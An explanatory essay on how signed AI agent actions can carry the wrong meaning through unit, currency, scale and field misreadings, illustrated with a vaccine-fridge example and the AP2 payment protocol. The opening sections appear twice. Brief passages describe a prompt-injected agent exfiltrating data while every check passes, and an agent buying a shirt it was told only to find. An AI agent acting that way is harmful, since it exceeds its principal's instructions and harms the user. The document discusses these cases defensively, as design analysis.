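# When an AI agent's authorized action means something else in practice: unit, currency and field misreadings

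## What is the gap between an authorized action and its effect?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software. With access to the right systems, it can pay an invoice, correct a customer's record or change a setting on a machine. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. Systems that take orders from agents often require proof, commonly a digital signature, that the principal authorized the request. But a request with valid proof can still do something the principal never meant. For example, a number may arrive without its unit, and the receiving machine may assume the wrong one. A semantic gap is the difference between what the principal meant by an authorized action and what the executing system does. It can occur without an attacker, even when all the software involved works as designed.

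### Principals, tool calls and signatures

A tool call is a structured request, usually a function name with named arguments, that a program outside the model carries out. If a clinic manager types "keep the vaccine fridge at 5 degrees", the agent might produce `set_temperature(device="fridge-2", value=5)`. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents get and use permissions, takes the moment of the call as its unit of analysis. It uses "principal" for any entity whose authority or accountability bears on the call, including the agent and the tool itself. For misreadings, the relevant principal is the person or organization whose wish the call should carry out. The review also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share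 of which take actions rather than only look up information.

The agent writes each call to fit the tool's schema, a machine-readable list of the tool's fields, their types and any constraints on them. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, every tool has a unique name and metadata describing its schema (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). An earlier version of the specification lists the parts of a tool's definition, including a description for human readers and an input schema written in JSON Schema (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A schema can require that `value` be a number, but 5 and 41 both pass that check unless the schema also specifies a unit or a range.

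Such omissions are common. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited 721,320 parameters in the published descriptions of 2,501 APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of calls a program offers to other programs). Only 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint a machine could check.

A digital signature uses two linked keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Software computes the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message. If a single byte of the message changes, the check fails. A successful check therefore shows that someone holding the private key approved these exact bytes, whether they encode a payment mandate or a thermostat setting.

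Surapani and colleagues call this key-holder non-repudiation: the holder of the key cannot credibly deny having signed. They distinguish it from intent non-repudiation, which would also prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect. Intent non-repudiation is an open problem, which they attribute to the model's probabilistic reasoning between the task a human approves and the call the agent sends. That is one reason, but the problem is older than language models. A person who types "5" without a unit and signs it by hand can run into it too.

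### A formal definition

Let *b* be the signed string of bytes. Let *P(b)* be the action that the principal takes *b* to order, and *S(b)* the action that the executing system decodes from it. A signature check is a function *V(k, b, s)* of the public key *k*, the bytes *b* and the signature *s*, and it returns true or false. A semantic gap exists when

*V(k, b, s)* = true and *P(b)* ≠ *S(b)*.

Neither *P* nor *S* is an input to *V*. If the same signed bytes go to two controllers, one working in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, the check succeeds at both, although at most one does what the principal wants. A longer key or a better signature scheme doesn't change this. Including the unit in the signed bytes helps if the receiving software uses it, because *P* and *S* then have fewer ways to differ.

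Principals seldom look at bytes, so *P(b)* is the answer the principal would give if asked what the signed request was for. If a manager wanted 5 °C, told the agent so and let it sign, *P(b)* is "hold 5 °C", whatever the agent wrote. The definition excludes cases where principals ask for the wrong thing and get it, and cases where the system decodes the request correctly but fails to carry it out.

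The error can occur before or after an action is signed. In a translation error, the agent turns the principal's intent into the wrong values before anyone signs or sends them. *SilentProbe* gives the example of a car-search tool whose description listed the vehicle's condition as "used or new", though the tool also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When Li and colleagues had models search for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 cases. The server executed the call as written and returned 21 plausible but wrong cars. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes this type of failure as the system solving "a plausible but unauthorized problem".

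In an interpretation error, the signed values are as intended but the receiving system reads them differently. Li and colleagues queried a people-search service for staff at companies with "51-200" employees, which most people would read as a range. The server required a comma instead of the hyphen, so it discarded the filter and returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter. With the comma, the search returned 28,417. All of these calls reported success. Because they were only searches, the only harm was a wrong answer, but the effect of a similar error in a call that moves money or changes equipment settings may be impossible to reverse.

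### A refrigerator set to 5

Suppose the clinic manager wants the vaccine refrigerator at 5 °C. CDC's *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2026) requires refrigerators to stay between 2 °C and 8 °C and gives 5 °C as an example of a midpoint setting. The agent writes `value=5`, the manager's key signs the command, and the controller verifies the signature. But the controller works in Fahrenheit, and 5 °F is (5 − 32) × 5/9 = −15 °C, so the refrigerator starts to freeze the vaccines.

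A refrigerated vaccine can be ruined before it reaches −15 °C. According to the toolkit, a single exposure to 0 °C or colder can completely destroy its potency. Inactivated vaccines may not look frozen afterwards, so staff could still inject them.

The example is awkward because 5 is a sensible number on both scales. The correct Fahrenheit setting would have been 41, but 5 °F is the upper limit of the range that the CDC toolkit gives for vaccine freezers, so there is no reason for a controller used in both refrigerators and freezers to reject it. The toolkit also warns that thermostats generally show levels of coldness, not temperatures, so on some dials 5 is just the step between 4 and 6.

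The schema determines whether the mistake is a translation or an interpretation error. If the schema declared Fahrenheit, the agent should have converted the value to 41, so this is a translation error. If it declared Celsius and somebody had switched the controller to Fahrenheit, this is an interpretation error. If it gave no unit, this is also an interpretation error, because the signed value is the one the manager intended and the controller reads it differently, though I doubt many people would blame the controller.

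## What is the gap between an authorized action and its effect?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software. With access to the right systems, it can pay an invoice, correct a customer's record or change the setting on a machine. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. Systems that take orders from agents often require proof, commonly a digital signature, that the principal authorized the request. Even when the proof is valid, the request can do something the principal never meant. For example, a number might arrive without its unit, and the receiving machine might assume the wrong one. A semantic gap is the difference between what the principal meant by an authorized action and what the executing system does. It can occur without an attacker and while all the software involved is working as designed.

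### Principals, tool calls and signatures

A tool call is a structured request, usually a function name with named arguments, that a program outside the model carries out. If a clinic manager types "keep the vaccine fridge at 5 degrees", the agent might produce `set_temperature(device="fridge-2", value=5)`. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents get and use permissions, takes the tool call as its unit of analysis. It uses "principal" broadly, for any entity whose authority or accountability bears on the call, including the agent and the tool. For misreadings, the principal that matters is the person or organization whose wish the call should carry out. The review also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share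 of which take actions rather than only look up information.

The agent writes each call to fit the tool's schema, the machine-readable list of the tool's fields, their types and any constraints on them. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, every tool has a unique name and metadata describing its schema (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). An earlier version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) lists the parts of a tool's definition, including a description for human readers and an input schema written in JSON Schema. A schema can require that `value` be a number, but both 5 and 41 pass that check unless whoever wrote the schema added a unit or a range.

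Such omissions are common. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited 721,320 parameters in the published descriptions of 2,501 APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of calls that one program offers to others). Only 15.2% had any constraint that a machine could check.

A digital signature uses two linked keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Software computes the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message. If a single byte of the message changes, the check fails. A successful check therefore shows that someone holding the private key approved these exact bytes, whether they encode a payment mandate or a thermostat setting.

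Surapani and colleagues call this key-holder non-repudiation: the holder of the key cannot credibly deny having signed. They distinguish it from intent non-repudiation, which would also prove that a human understood and intended the specific effect. Intent non-repudiation remains an open problem, in their view because a model's probabilistic reasoning comes between the task a human approves and the call the agent finally sends. But the problem predates language models and can occur without one, as when a person types "5" without a unit and signs it by hand.

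### A formal definition

Let *b* be the signed string of bytes. Let *P(b)* be the action that the principal takes *b* to order, and *S(b)* the action that the executing system decodes from it. A signature check is a function *V(k, b, s)* of the public key *k*, the bytes *b* and the signature *s*, and it returns true or false. A semantic gap exists when

*V(k, b, s)* = true and *P(b)* ≠ *S(b)*.

*V* takes neither *P* nor *S* as an input. If the same signed bytes go to two controllers, one working in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit, the check succeeds at both, although at most one of them does what the principal wants. A longer key or a better signature scheme would not change this. Including the unit in the signed bytes helps by leaving less room for *P* and *S* to differ, but only if the receiving software uses the unit.

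Principals seldom look at bytes, so *P(b)* is the answer the principal would give if asked what the signed request was for. If a manager wants 5 °C, tells the agent so and lets it sign, *P(b)* is "hold 5 °C", whatever the agent actually wrote. The definition excludes cases where the principal asks for the wrong thing and gets it, and cases where the system decodes the request correctly but fails to carry it out.

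An error can occur before or after an action is signed. In a translation error, the agent turns the principal's intent into the wrong values before anyone signs or sends them. Li and colleagues found an example in a car-search tool. Its description gave the vehicle's condition as "used or new", though the tool also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the researchers had models search for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 cases. The server executed the call as written and returned 21 plausible cars, but they were the wrong ones. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes this type of failure as solving "a plausible but unauthorized problem".

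In an interpretation error, the signed values are as intended but the receiving system interprets them differently. Li and colleagues also queried a people-search service for staff at companies with "51-200" employees, which most people would read as a range. The server expected a comma instead of the hyphen, so it discarded the filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. The version with the comma returned 28,417. All of these calls reported success. Because they were only searches, the only harm was a wrong answer, but a similar error in a call that moves money or sets equipment can do irreversible harm.

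### A refrigerator set to 5

Suppose the clinic manager wants the vaccine refrigerator at 5 °C. CDC's *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2026) requires refrigerators to stay between 2 °C and 8 °C and gives 5 °C as its example of a midpoint setting. The agent writes `value=5` in a command signed with the manager's key, and the controller verifies the signature. But the controller works in Fahrenheit. Five degrees Fahrenheit is (5 − 32) × 5/9 = −15 °C, so the refrigerator starts to freeze the vaccines.

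A refrigerated vaccine can be ruined before it reaches −15 °C. According to the toolkit, a single exposure to 0 °C or colder can completely destroy its potency. Inactivated vaccines may not look frozen, so staff could keep injecting them.

The example is awkward because 5 is a sensible setting in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The correct Fahrenheit setting would have been 41, but 5 °F is the warm limit of CDC's range for vaccine freezers, so a controller that a manufacturer fits to both refrigerators and freezers would have no basis for rejecting it. According to the toolkit, thermostats generally show levels of coldness rather than temperatures, so on some dials 5 is one of those levels.

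Whether the mistake is a translation or an interpretation error depends on the schema. If the schema declared Fahrenheit, the agent should have converted the value to 41, so this is a translation error. If it declared Celsius and somebody had switched the controller to Fahrenheit, this is an interpretation error. If it gave no unit, this is also an interpretation error, because the signed value is still the one the manager intended and the controller reads it differently. In that case, most of the blame lies with whoever left the unit out.

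The clinic is imaginary, but real clinics do have to guard against confusing Fahrenheit and Celsius. The *Checklist for Safe Vaccine Storage and Handling* (2024), from the vaccination-education group Immunize.org, has staff confirm that they never mix the two in temperature logs. Freezing vaccines by mistake is also expensive. CTV News' *Fridge failure spoils $133,000 worth of non-COVID vaccines at MLHU* describes a refrigerator at a health unit in London, Ontario, that fell to −10 °C and spoiled 3,627 doses. The refrigerator had malfunctioned, and an alarm brought staff back within about 40 minutes. A controller set to −15 °C might not raise an alarm of its own, since the temperature would match the setting.

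A real case of this kind of misreading appeared in July 2026 on the forum of Home Assistant, a home-automation program, where teiln999 (2026) complained that an air conditioner set to 20 °C now showed −6.7 °C. Another owner's bug report, copied into the same thread, showed that the device had sent 190, meaning 19.0 °C, but that the metadata from Tuya, the platform behind the device, labelled the field as Fahrenheit. Home Assistant correctly read the number as 19.0 but treated it as Fahrenheit and displayed −7.2 °C. The first owner blamed a software update because going back to the old version fixed the fault, but the other had restored an old backup with no effect and suspected that Tuya had changed its metadata. This case involved no agent or signature, and the complaint concerned a displayed value, not a command.

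### Six kinds of misreading

| Kind | A case |
|---|---|
| Unit | The manager means 5 °C and the controller applies 5 °F. |
| Scale | A device encodes 19.0 °C as 190, and other software takes it for 190 °C. |
| Currency | A buyer approves 500 Canadian dollars and the seller's system charges 500 US dollars. |
| Swapped field | A courier order carries the pickup address in the delivery field. |
| Code or vocabulary | A search for `vice_president` finds nobody, because the database's code is `vp`. |
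| Identifier | An agent orders from supplier 1042 on the buyer's list, but in the ordering system 1042 is a different company. |

In a real case of mismatched vocabulary, Li and colleagues got 28,417 results with `vp` and none with `vice_president`, though both calls returned success. The schema declared the field only as text, so it did not rule out `vice_president`.

In every row, the wrong reading is allowed and has a value of the right type. Unit and scale errors change a quantity by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows both conventions can work out the intended quantity from the result. Money is especially prone to scale errors, since some systems count in dollars and others in cents. The size of a currency error depends on that day's exchange rate. Swapping fields puts correct values in the wrong places. Arithmetic can't correct a wrong identifier, because a number such as 1042 only identifies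 a supplier, and its distance from the right number has no meaning.

### Honest misreading and hijacked agents

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a paper on how to identify AI agents and hold them accountable, reviews about 80 sources and identifies five gaps that existing technology and regulation leave open. The researchers consider the semantic intent gap the most fundamental. They call it a category error to assume "that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness", which would mean trusting a signature for more than it proves.

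In one example, an attacker takes over an agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read. The agent runs inside a protected area of a processor, and the hardware correctly certifies that nobody has altered the code. A cryptographic proof correctly shows that the agent had permission to open a database. The agent then copies out sensitive data. Every check passes because none of them tests why the agent acted as it did.

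The logical point applies equally to the refrigerator, but the rest of the argument mostly does not. Otsuka and colleagues mention invented tool calls and drift between model versions as other ways an authenticated agent can act outside its mandate, but they worry chiefly about corrupted reasoning, and the research they call for would verify that an agent's reasoning is genuine and not hijacked. The refrigerator agent would pass such a test, because its whole chain of thought could show a sincere attempt to keep vaccines at 5 °C.

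Honest misreading looks like an easier problem than proving intent. Otsuka and colleagues doubt whether anyone can ever prove intent cryptographically, and they suggest that technical verification may have to give way to human governance at that point. When a unit is missing, the two sides disagree about a convention, which they can write down.

### Why nobody has a count

No one has published how often deployed agents carry out authorized actions with the wrong meaning, partly because a successful call leaves no error to count. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request, and notes that nothing in the response marks it. The researchers sent plausible mistakes, such as misnamed filters, to 15 public research APIs.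 Eleven returned a silent failure for at least one mistake, in the worst case with a count 691 times too large.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly distinguishes signalled failures, such as a timeout, from unsignalled ones, which return a success-like status with empty, cut-off or corrupted content. An attentive reader might still notice an empty reply. The refrigerator error would be harder to notice, because the log would show a valid signature, an accepted command and a temperature that matches the setting. Staff who found the vaccines frozen would probably suspect the compressor first.

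The other obstacle is that only the principal knows what they meant. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that a system can predict whether an agent's action will stay under budget and confirm it afterwards, but can't confirm whether the action did what the user wanted, because the evidence is in the user's head. They consider complaints and corrections a poor substitute for that evidence, since people judge by how things turned out and tolerate a good deal that they never asked for.

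Bhatia and Neuman describe a real limit for vague requests, but their claim is too strong for most unit and currency errors. The clinic manager could say quickly and reliably whether −15 °C was intended, but somebody would first have to notice the number and ask. People are more likely to do that for large errors than for small ones, so the known cases are probably a skewed sample. Automated audits do not solve this problem either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which compares a server's answers with and without a given filter, could not detect the models that settled for `used` cars, because detecting them requires knowing what the task was.

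In experiments, researchers avoid this difficulty by writing the tasks themselves, so they know the intended result in advance and can check each call against it. The error rate they measure applies to those tasks, which may be easier or harder than what real principals ask for.

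## What does a signature on an agent's action prove?

When an agent buys something, several parties hold signing keys, and the agent writes much of what they sign. A signature proves approval of the signed bytes, but what else it proves about the principal's wishes depends on who wrote the text, who saw it and whose key signed it.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) assigns these jobs for purchases. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a principal allows an agent to buy or pay. The first version had Intent Mandates and Cart Mandates. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has Checkout Mandates, which cover what the agent may buy, and Payment Mandates, which cover how much it may pay, to whom and by what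 means. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has yet to choose, and a closed mandate authorizes one specific purchase.

### One purchase, step by step

The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, priced at $199. Suppose a buyer asks a shopping agent to get them for at most $200 as soon as they go on sale, then goes to lunch.

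The agent first drafts two open mandates. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the buyer wants. In the sample, the open Checkout Mandate lists one acceptable product, a quantity of one and one allowed merchant. The open Payment Mandate allows a payment of 0 to 20,000 US cents, names the same merchant and includes a hash of the open Checkout Mandate. (A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash.) Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them, and both expire after an hour.

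The agent sends the drafts to a trusted surface, AP2's term for a screen that all parties trust to obtain the buyer's consent. This could be a wallet app, or a part of the shopping app that uses no language model. The surface shows the drafts to the buyer, confirms the buyer's identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates. It can sign with a key that belongs to a credential the buyer got from a bank or another issuer. Or the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key. The buyer then needs no key, and the signature shows only that the company vouches for the buyer's consent.

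While the buyer is at lunch, the agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the items, prices and currency. The agent writes two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The closed Checkout Mandate contains the merchant's signed checkout. The closed Payment Mandate gives the merchant, the card and the exact amount, 19,900 cents. Hashes link both mandates to this checkout and to the open mandates the buyer approved.

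The agent then sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks them and issues a payment token. The merchant receives the token and the Checkout Mandates, compares them with the current cart, checks the buyer's limits and requests payment. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout before processing the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

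| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants; the agent's public key | Trusted surface, with the buyer's key or the agent provider's | Merchant |
| Closed Checkout | The merchant's signed checkout and its hash | Agent | Merchant |
| Open Payment | Limits on amount, payee and payment method; the agent's public key | Trusted surface, with the buyer's key or the agent provider's | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
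| Closed Payment | Exact amount, currency, payee and payment method; the hash of the checkout | Agent | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |

A buyer who stays for the whole purchase doesn't need open mandates. The trusted surface shows the final checkout, and the buyer approves the closed mandates directly.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use one. Merchants, credential providers and payment processors may use language models to communicate, but every check that AP2 assigns to them must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. These checks cover signatures, hashes and the buyer's limits. If the code doesn't recognize a type of limit, it must treat that limit as violated. The documentation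 also suggests keeping the agent's signing key behind a tool that checks each closed mandate before signing it.

Under these rules, the model still has to work out what the buyer wants, draft the mandates and choose the purchase. Translation errors can occur in any of these tasks.

### Canonicalization

Mandates and checkouts are written in JSON, a text format in which the same data can be written in many ways. Programs can add spaces, reorder fields or write 19900 as 19900.0, and any of these changes would break a signature. Canonicalization prevents this by converting the data to one fixed sequence of bytes before signing. For example, `{"currency": "USD", "amount": 19900.0}` and `{"amount":19900, "currency":"USD"}` both become `{"amount":19900,"currency":"USD"}`.

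UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol, handles carts and checkouts, and AP2 can run inside it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires the merchant to canonicalize the checkout, leaving out the field that will hold the signature, and then sign the result. UCP uses a published scheme called JCS, which removes spaces, sorts fields by name and writes each number in a single way. UCP skips canonicalization for ordinary requests because the recipient checks them immediately. But a mandate may serve as evidence months later, after passing through the shopping platform, the merchant, the payment processor and the card network, any of which may have rewritten the JSON. With JCS, each of them can still reconstruct the exact bytes the merchant signed.

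A signature protects only the bytes. In JSON, 19900 is just a number with no unit. If one merchant writes $199 as 199 and another writes it as 19900, both checkouts have a proper canonical form and can carry a valid signature. JCS can even remove a clue to the unit by turning 200.00 into 200, so an amount that a reader would have taken for dollars now looks like a whole number of cents.

AP2's documentation accidentally shows how the signed bytes can differ from what a person reads. The sample checkout, as decoded for human readers, gives the price of the sneakers as 199.0, but the encoded version printed below it, which the signature covers, contains 19900.

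### Typed fields

Ethereum, a blockchain whose programs (called smart contracts) can hold and transfer money, has a standard for signing data with named and typed fields. It is called EIP-712. One common use is a permit, a message in which the owner of some digital tokens lets another account spend up to a set amount. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, list signed permits among the ways to give an agent a spending limit. A typical permit has this structure:

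`Permit(address owner,address spender,uint256 value,uint256 nonce,uint256 deadline)`

The wallet hashes this line to get a type hash, and then hashes the type hash together with the values of the fields. It combines the result with a domain separator, a hash that identifies the application, usually by its name, version, blockchain and contract address. The wallet signs the final digest:

digest = *H*(0x1901 ‖ domain separator ‖ *H*(type hash ‖ field values)),

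where *H* is the hash function Keccak-256, 0x1901 is a fixed two-byte prefix and ‖ joins strings of bytes.

A signature that includes a type hash is more informative than one over plain JSON. The type hash covers the names and order of the fields, so if the receiving software lists `spender` before `owner`, it computes a different digest and rejects the signature. A permit signed for one token contract fails at another. Wallets can also show the user labelled fields instead of a string of hexadecimal digits.

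The types specify little about what the values mean. A `uint256` is any whole number from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1. The permit uses it for an amount of tokens, a counter and a time in seconds, so the type would let software put any of these in the place of another. The type also doesn't include a unit. A `value` of 1,000,000 is one whole token if the token has six decimal places, but a trillionth of a token if it has 18, and both are common. A wallet can, however, use the signed contract address to look up the number of decimal places.

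A careful developer could put the unit into a field's name. If a contract uses `amountCents` and the signer's software uses `amountDollars`, the type hashes differ and the signature check fails, so the mismatch is caught instead of possibly being misread. But an agent could still put 199 into `amountCents` for a $199 payment, because the field name is only text under EIP-712. An AP2 Payment Mandate doesn't state the scale of its amount. It contains a version label, `mandate.payment.1`, and a developer has to read the documentation to learn that this version uses minor units, the smallest standard subdivision of the currency.

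### When the buyer is away

Once the buyer leaves, the merchant and the credential provider can learn what the buyer wants only from the open mandates. They reject any purchase outside the signed limits, but they can't detect a purchase that meets those limits but that the buyer wouldn't accept. If the agent makes a mistake in the limits before the buyer signs them, the merchant and the credential provider enforce the mistaken limits.

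In the sneaker example, with a limit of 20,000 US cents, the checks would work out as follows.

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent picks a different model that costs $279. | Rejected: wrong product and over the limit |
| The agent orders two pairs. | Rejected: wrong quantity |
| The merchant charges in Canadian dollars. | Rejected: wrong currency |
| The agent drafts the limit as 2,000,000 cents and the buyer approves it. | Passes, at any price up to $20,000 |
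| A Canadian buyer means 200 Canadian dollars, but the agent drafts the limit in US dollars. | Passes, at up to 200 US dollars |
| A British buyer wants a UK size 9, but the agent lists the US size 9. | Passes, and the shoes are about two sizes too small |
| The agent writes the final payment as 199 cents. | Passes the limit, because 199 is between 0 and 20,000 |

The shoe size mistake is a unit error inside an identifier. The product code in AP2's sample ends in `womens_9_0`, which doesn't specify a sizing system. The merchant checks only that the code in the cart is on the buyer's list. The $1.99 payment would pass the range check, so the merchant or its processor would have to notice that it doesn't match the price. A minimum such as 15,000 cents would catch it earlier, but the sample sets the minimum at 0.

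The currency check is useful when the mandate names the right currency. Under UCP, the merchant chooses the checkout currency based on the buyer's address and other signals. If the shop charges in US dollars and the agent correctly wrote Canadian dollars, the payment fails, but if the agent guessed US dollars, the payment passes the check.

A verifier can also misread the limit itself. AP2 offers a budget that caps total spending across repeated purchases, but its documentation gives no unit for it. The example budget is 1000.00, while payments are in minor units, such as cents. A verifier that compared the two numbers directly would block the $199 sneakers, because 19,900 is more than 1,000. Somebody would notice that quickly, but the opposite error is worse. If the agent wrote a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and the verifier read the figure as dollars, the agent could spend $100,000. Even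 the documentation's example of a simple price range has a maximum of 100.50, although the table above it requires whole numbers of cents.

AP2's designers argue that even if an agent chooses badly, the limits strictly bound the worst case. This is true whenever the limits are right. An agent that gets confused after the buyer has signed can't switch to another merchant, order a different product or pay $2,000. The designers also recommend short expiry times, and a merchant that is unsure what the buyer wants can require the buyer to come back and confirm. Before the buyer leaves, the agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, which gives the buyer one chance to notice two extra zeros.

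Zhang and colleagues note that an agent with advance permission can make a series of acceptable payments that together exceed what the user intended, because most of the limits they surveyed apply to one payment at a time. AP2's budget is meant to prevent this, but it works only if someone keeps a correct running total. Zhang and colleagues also point out that later payments go ahead without anyone reconsidering their purpose. For example, an agent may keep ordering printer paper every month after the buyer has closed the office.

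### Proving that a request satisfies a policy

AP2's verifiers check the purchase against the buyer's limits. Two proposals from 2026 tie requests to policies more tightly, in different ways.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The public part of their statement includes the agent's identity, a hash of the request, a hash of the context, the identifier of a policy, a one-time number and a timestamp. The private part includes the agent's secret key and the full request. The proof is valid only if

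BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy,

where ∧ means "and". In words, the agent knows the secret behind its identity, the request and the context match their hashes, and the request satisfies the policy. A gateway also rejects proofs that are out of date or that someone has used before.

Their prototype implements part of this. It doesn't yet cover context, and its policy is fixed in the circuit, the set of equations that the proof has to satisfy. It takes about 0.35 seconds to create a proof and 0.31 seconds to check one, including software startup. The researchers note that even with a valid proof, the agent may have had something else in mind, the system may later execute a different request, and the policy in the circuit may not be the one the organization intended. Suppose a clinic's policy is that the refrigerator setting must be between 2 and 8. A request for 5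 satisfies it, and the proof is valid even if the controller works in Fahrenheit.

The other proposal controls which calls an agent can make. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, have staff write each step of a workflow as a template. The template names a tool, fixes some of its arguments and restricts others, for example to a list of approved values. The staff member's software then links the steps, starting from the last one:

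*Bᵢ* = *Tᵢ* ‖ *H*(*Bᵢ₊₁*),

where *Tᵢ* is the template for step *i* and *Bᵢ* is the block that contains it. The last block ends in zeros. The staff member signs only the hash of the first block and the number of blocks, but since each block contains the hash of the next, that one signature protects the content and order of the whole workflow.

At run time, a controller that uses no language model verifies the signature and releases one template at a time. When the agent proposes a tool call, the controller allows it only if the template is genuine and the arguments satisfy it. How strictly an argument must match depends on what it is. Identifiers and web addresses must match byte for byte, but some lists can be in any order. Invoice items can also be in any order, but repetitions matter because two identical charges are not the same as one.

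In Weng and colleagues' tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks on agents to almost zero while keeping performance on normal work acceptable. Their system should also stop some honest mistakes, although they didn't design it for that. If a template fixes a payment at 19,900 cents, the agent can't send 199. But the staff member who writes the template must then translate the intent into values, and if they get the unit wrong, the controller will enforce the wrong value. The approach also suits only work that staff can plan in advance, and Weng and colleagues exclude agents that explore freely.

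Neither proposal tests what a policy means. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat a policy's meaning as a governance question, along with who may change the policy and how to track its versions. The zero-knowledge proof seems the less useful of the two against misreadings, because its main advantage over an ordinary check is hiding data from the verifier. Hiding the request also prevents anyone at the gateway from noticing an unusual number.

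### What a signed record can settle

In a dispute, an investigator can collect the mandates and receipts from the parties that kept them. Under AP2's rules, the investigator verifies the mandates again, recomputes the checkout hash and confirms that each receipt refers to the right closed mandate. If everything matches, the records can serve as evidence of what the user and each other party saw. AP2 is meant to give card networks better evidence for deciding who should pay, not to make that decision. The specification leaves out the dispute process, including how long to keep the records.

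This evidence can settle many ordinary disputes. It can show that the merchant charged more than the checkout it signed, that the agent went to a shop the buyer never approved, or that the price was within a limit the buyer now denies setting. If the agent's provider signed for the buyer, the investigator also has to trust that the provider asked the buyer first.

How well the record shows what the buyer saw depends on the trusted surface. In one sample request to a wallet, the agent supplies both the text for the confirmation screen, which is "USD 150.00", and the separate value in the mandate, which is 15000. If the two amounts differed, the buyer would read one and sign the other.

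The record also lacks the buyer's original words. The old Intent Mandate had a field where the agent described the request in ordinary language, and the user confirmed that description. Version 0.2 has no equivalent standard field. If an agent turned "at most $200" into a limit of $20,000 and the buyer approved it without looking closely, the signed record would support the merchant. The buyer's best evidence would be a chat log held by the company whose agent made the mistake.

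In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a similar gap. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer records the order, the agent's provider records the instruction and the payment service records the charge. All three records can be accurate, yet nothing connects the charge to the task. Luitel wants the provider to keep the original request, turn it into limits that other systems can enforce and have the user approve those limits before the agent starts.

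The shirt example is a stronger objection to ordinary login tokens than to AP2, because a shop that follows AP2 must have a Checkout Mandate before it completes a sale, and a user who only wanted a search would have had no reason to approve one. Luitel's proposal to keep the original request would still help with misreadings, because an investigator could compare the user's words with the limits the agent derived from them. But keeping the request would reduce the user's privacy. AP2's designers deliberately keep the user's conversation with the agent away from merchants and banks, so the provider would have to hold the request until a dispute arose.

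### Who pays for the mistake

US law on this was still unsettled in late 2026. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections for people whose agents make mistakes "murky". *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026), which covers a discussion at a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

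The shopper's grounds for a dispute also depend on whether they paid by credit or debit card. Credit-card rules cover goods that the buyer did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. For debit cards, much depends on whether the payment was unauthorized, and the federal rules generally don't treat a payment as unauthorized if it was made by a person to whom the customer gave access to the account. It is unclear whether a software agent counts as such a person. Either way, it is hard to argue that a payment resulting from a misread unit was unauthorized when the customer's signature is on the mandate.

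Some banks have tried to establish in their terms who is responsible for an agent's actions. Wells Fargo told its customers that they are responsible for how their agents handle their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers.

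At the November conference, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that the AI provider should bear the loss when its software exceeds its instructions. That would give the provider a reason to prevent translation errors, which it is better placed to do than the customer or the bank. When an amount is misread, though, someone would have to decide which instructions count. If a buyer typed "$200" and then signed a mandate for $20,000, a $5,000 purchase would exceed the typed amount but fall within the signed mandate.

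## How does a value change meaning between agent and tool?

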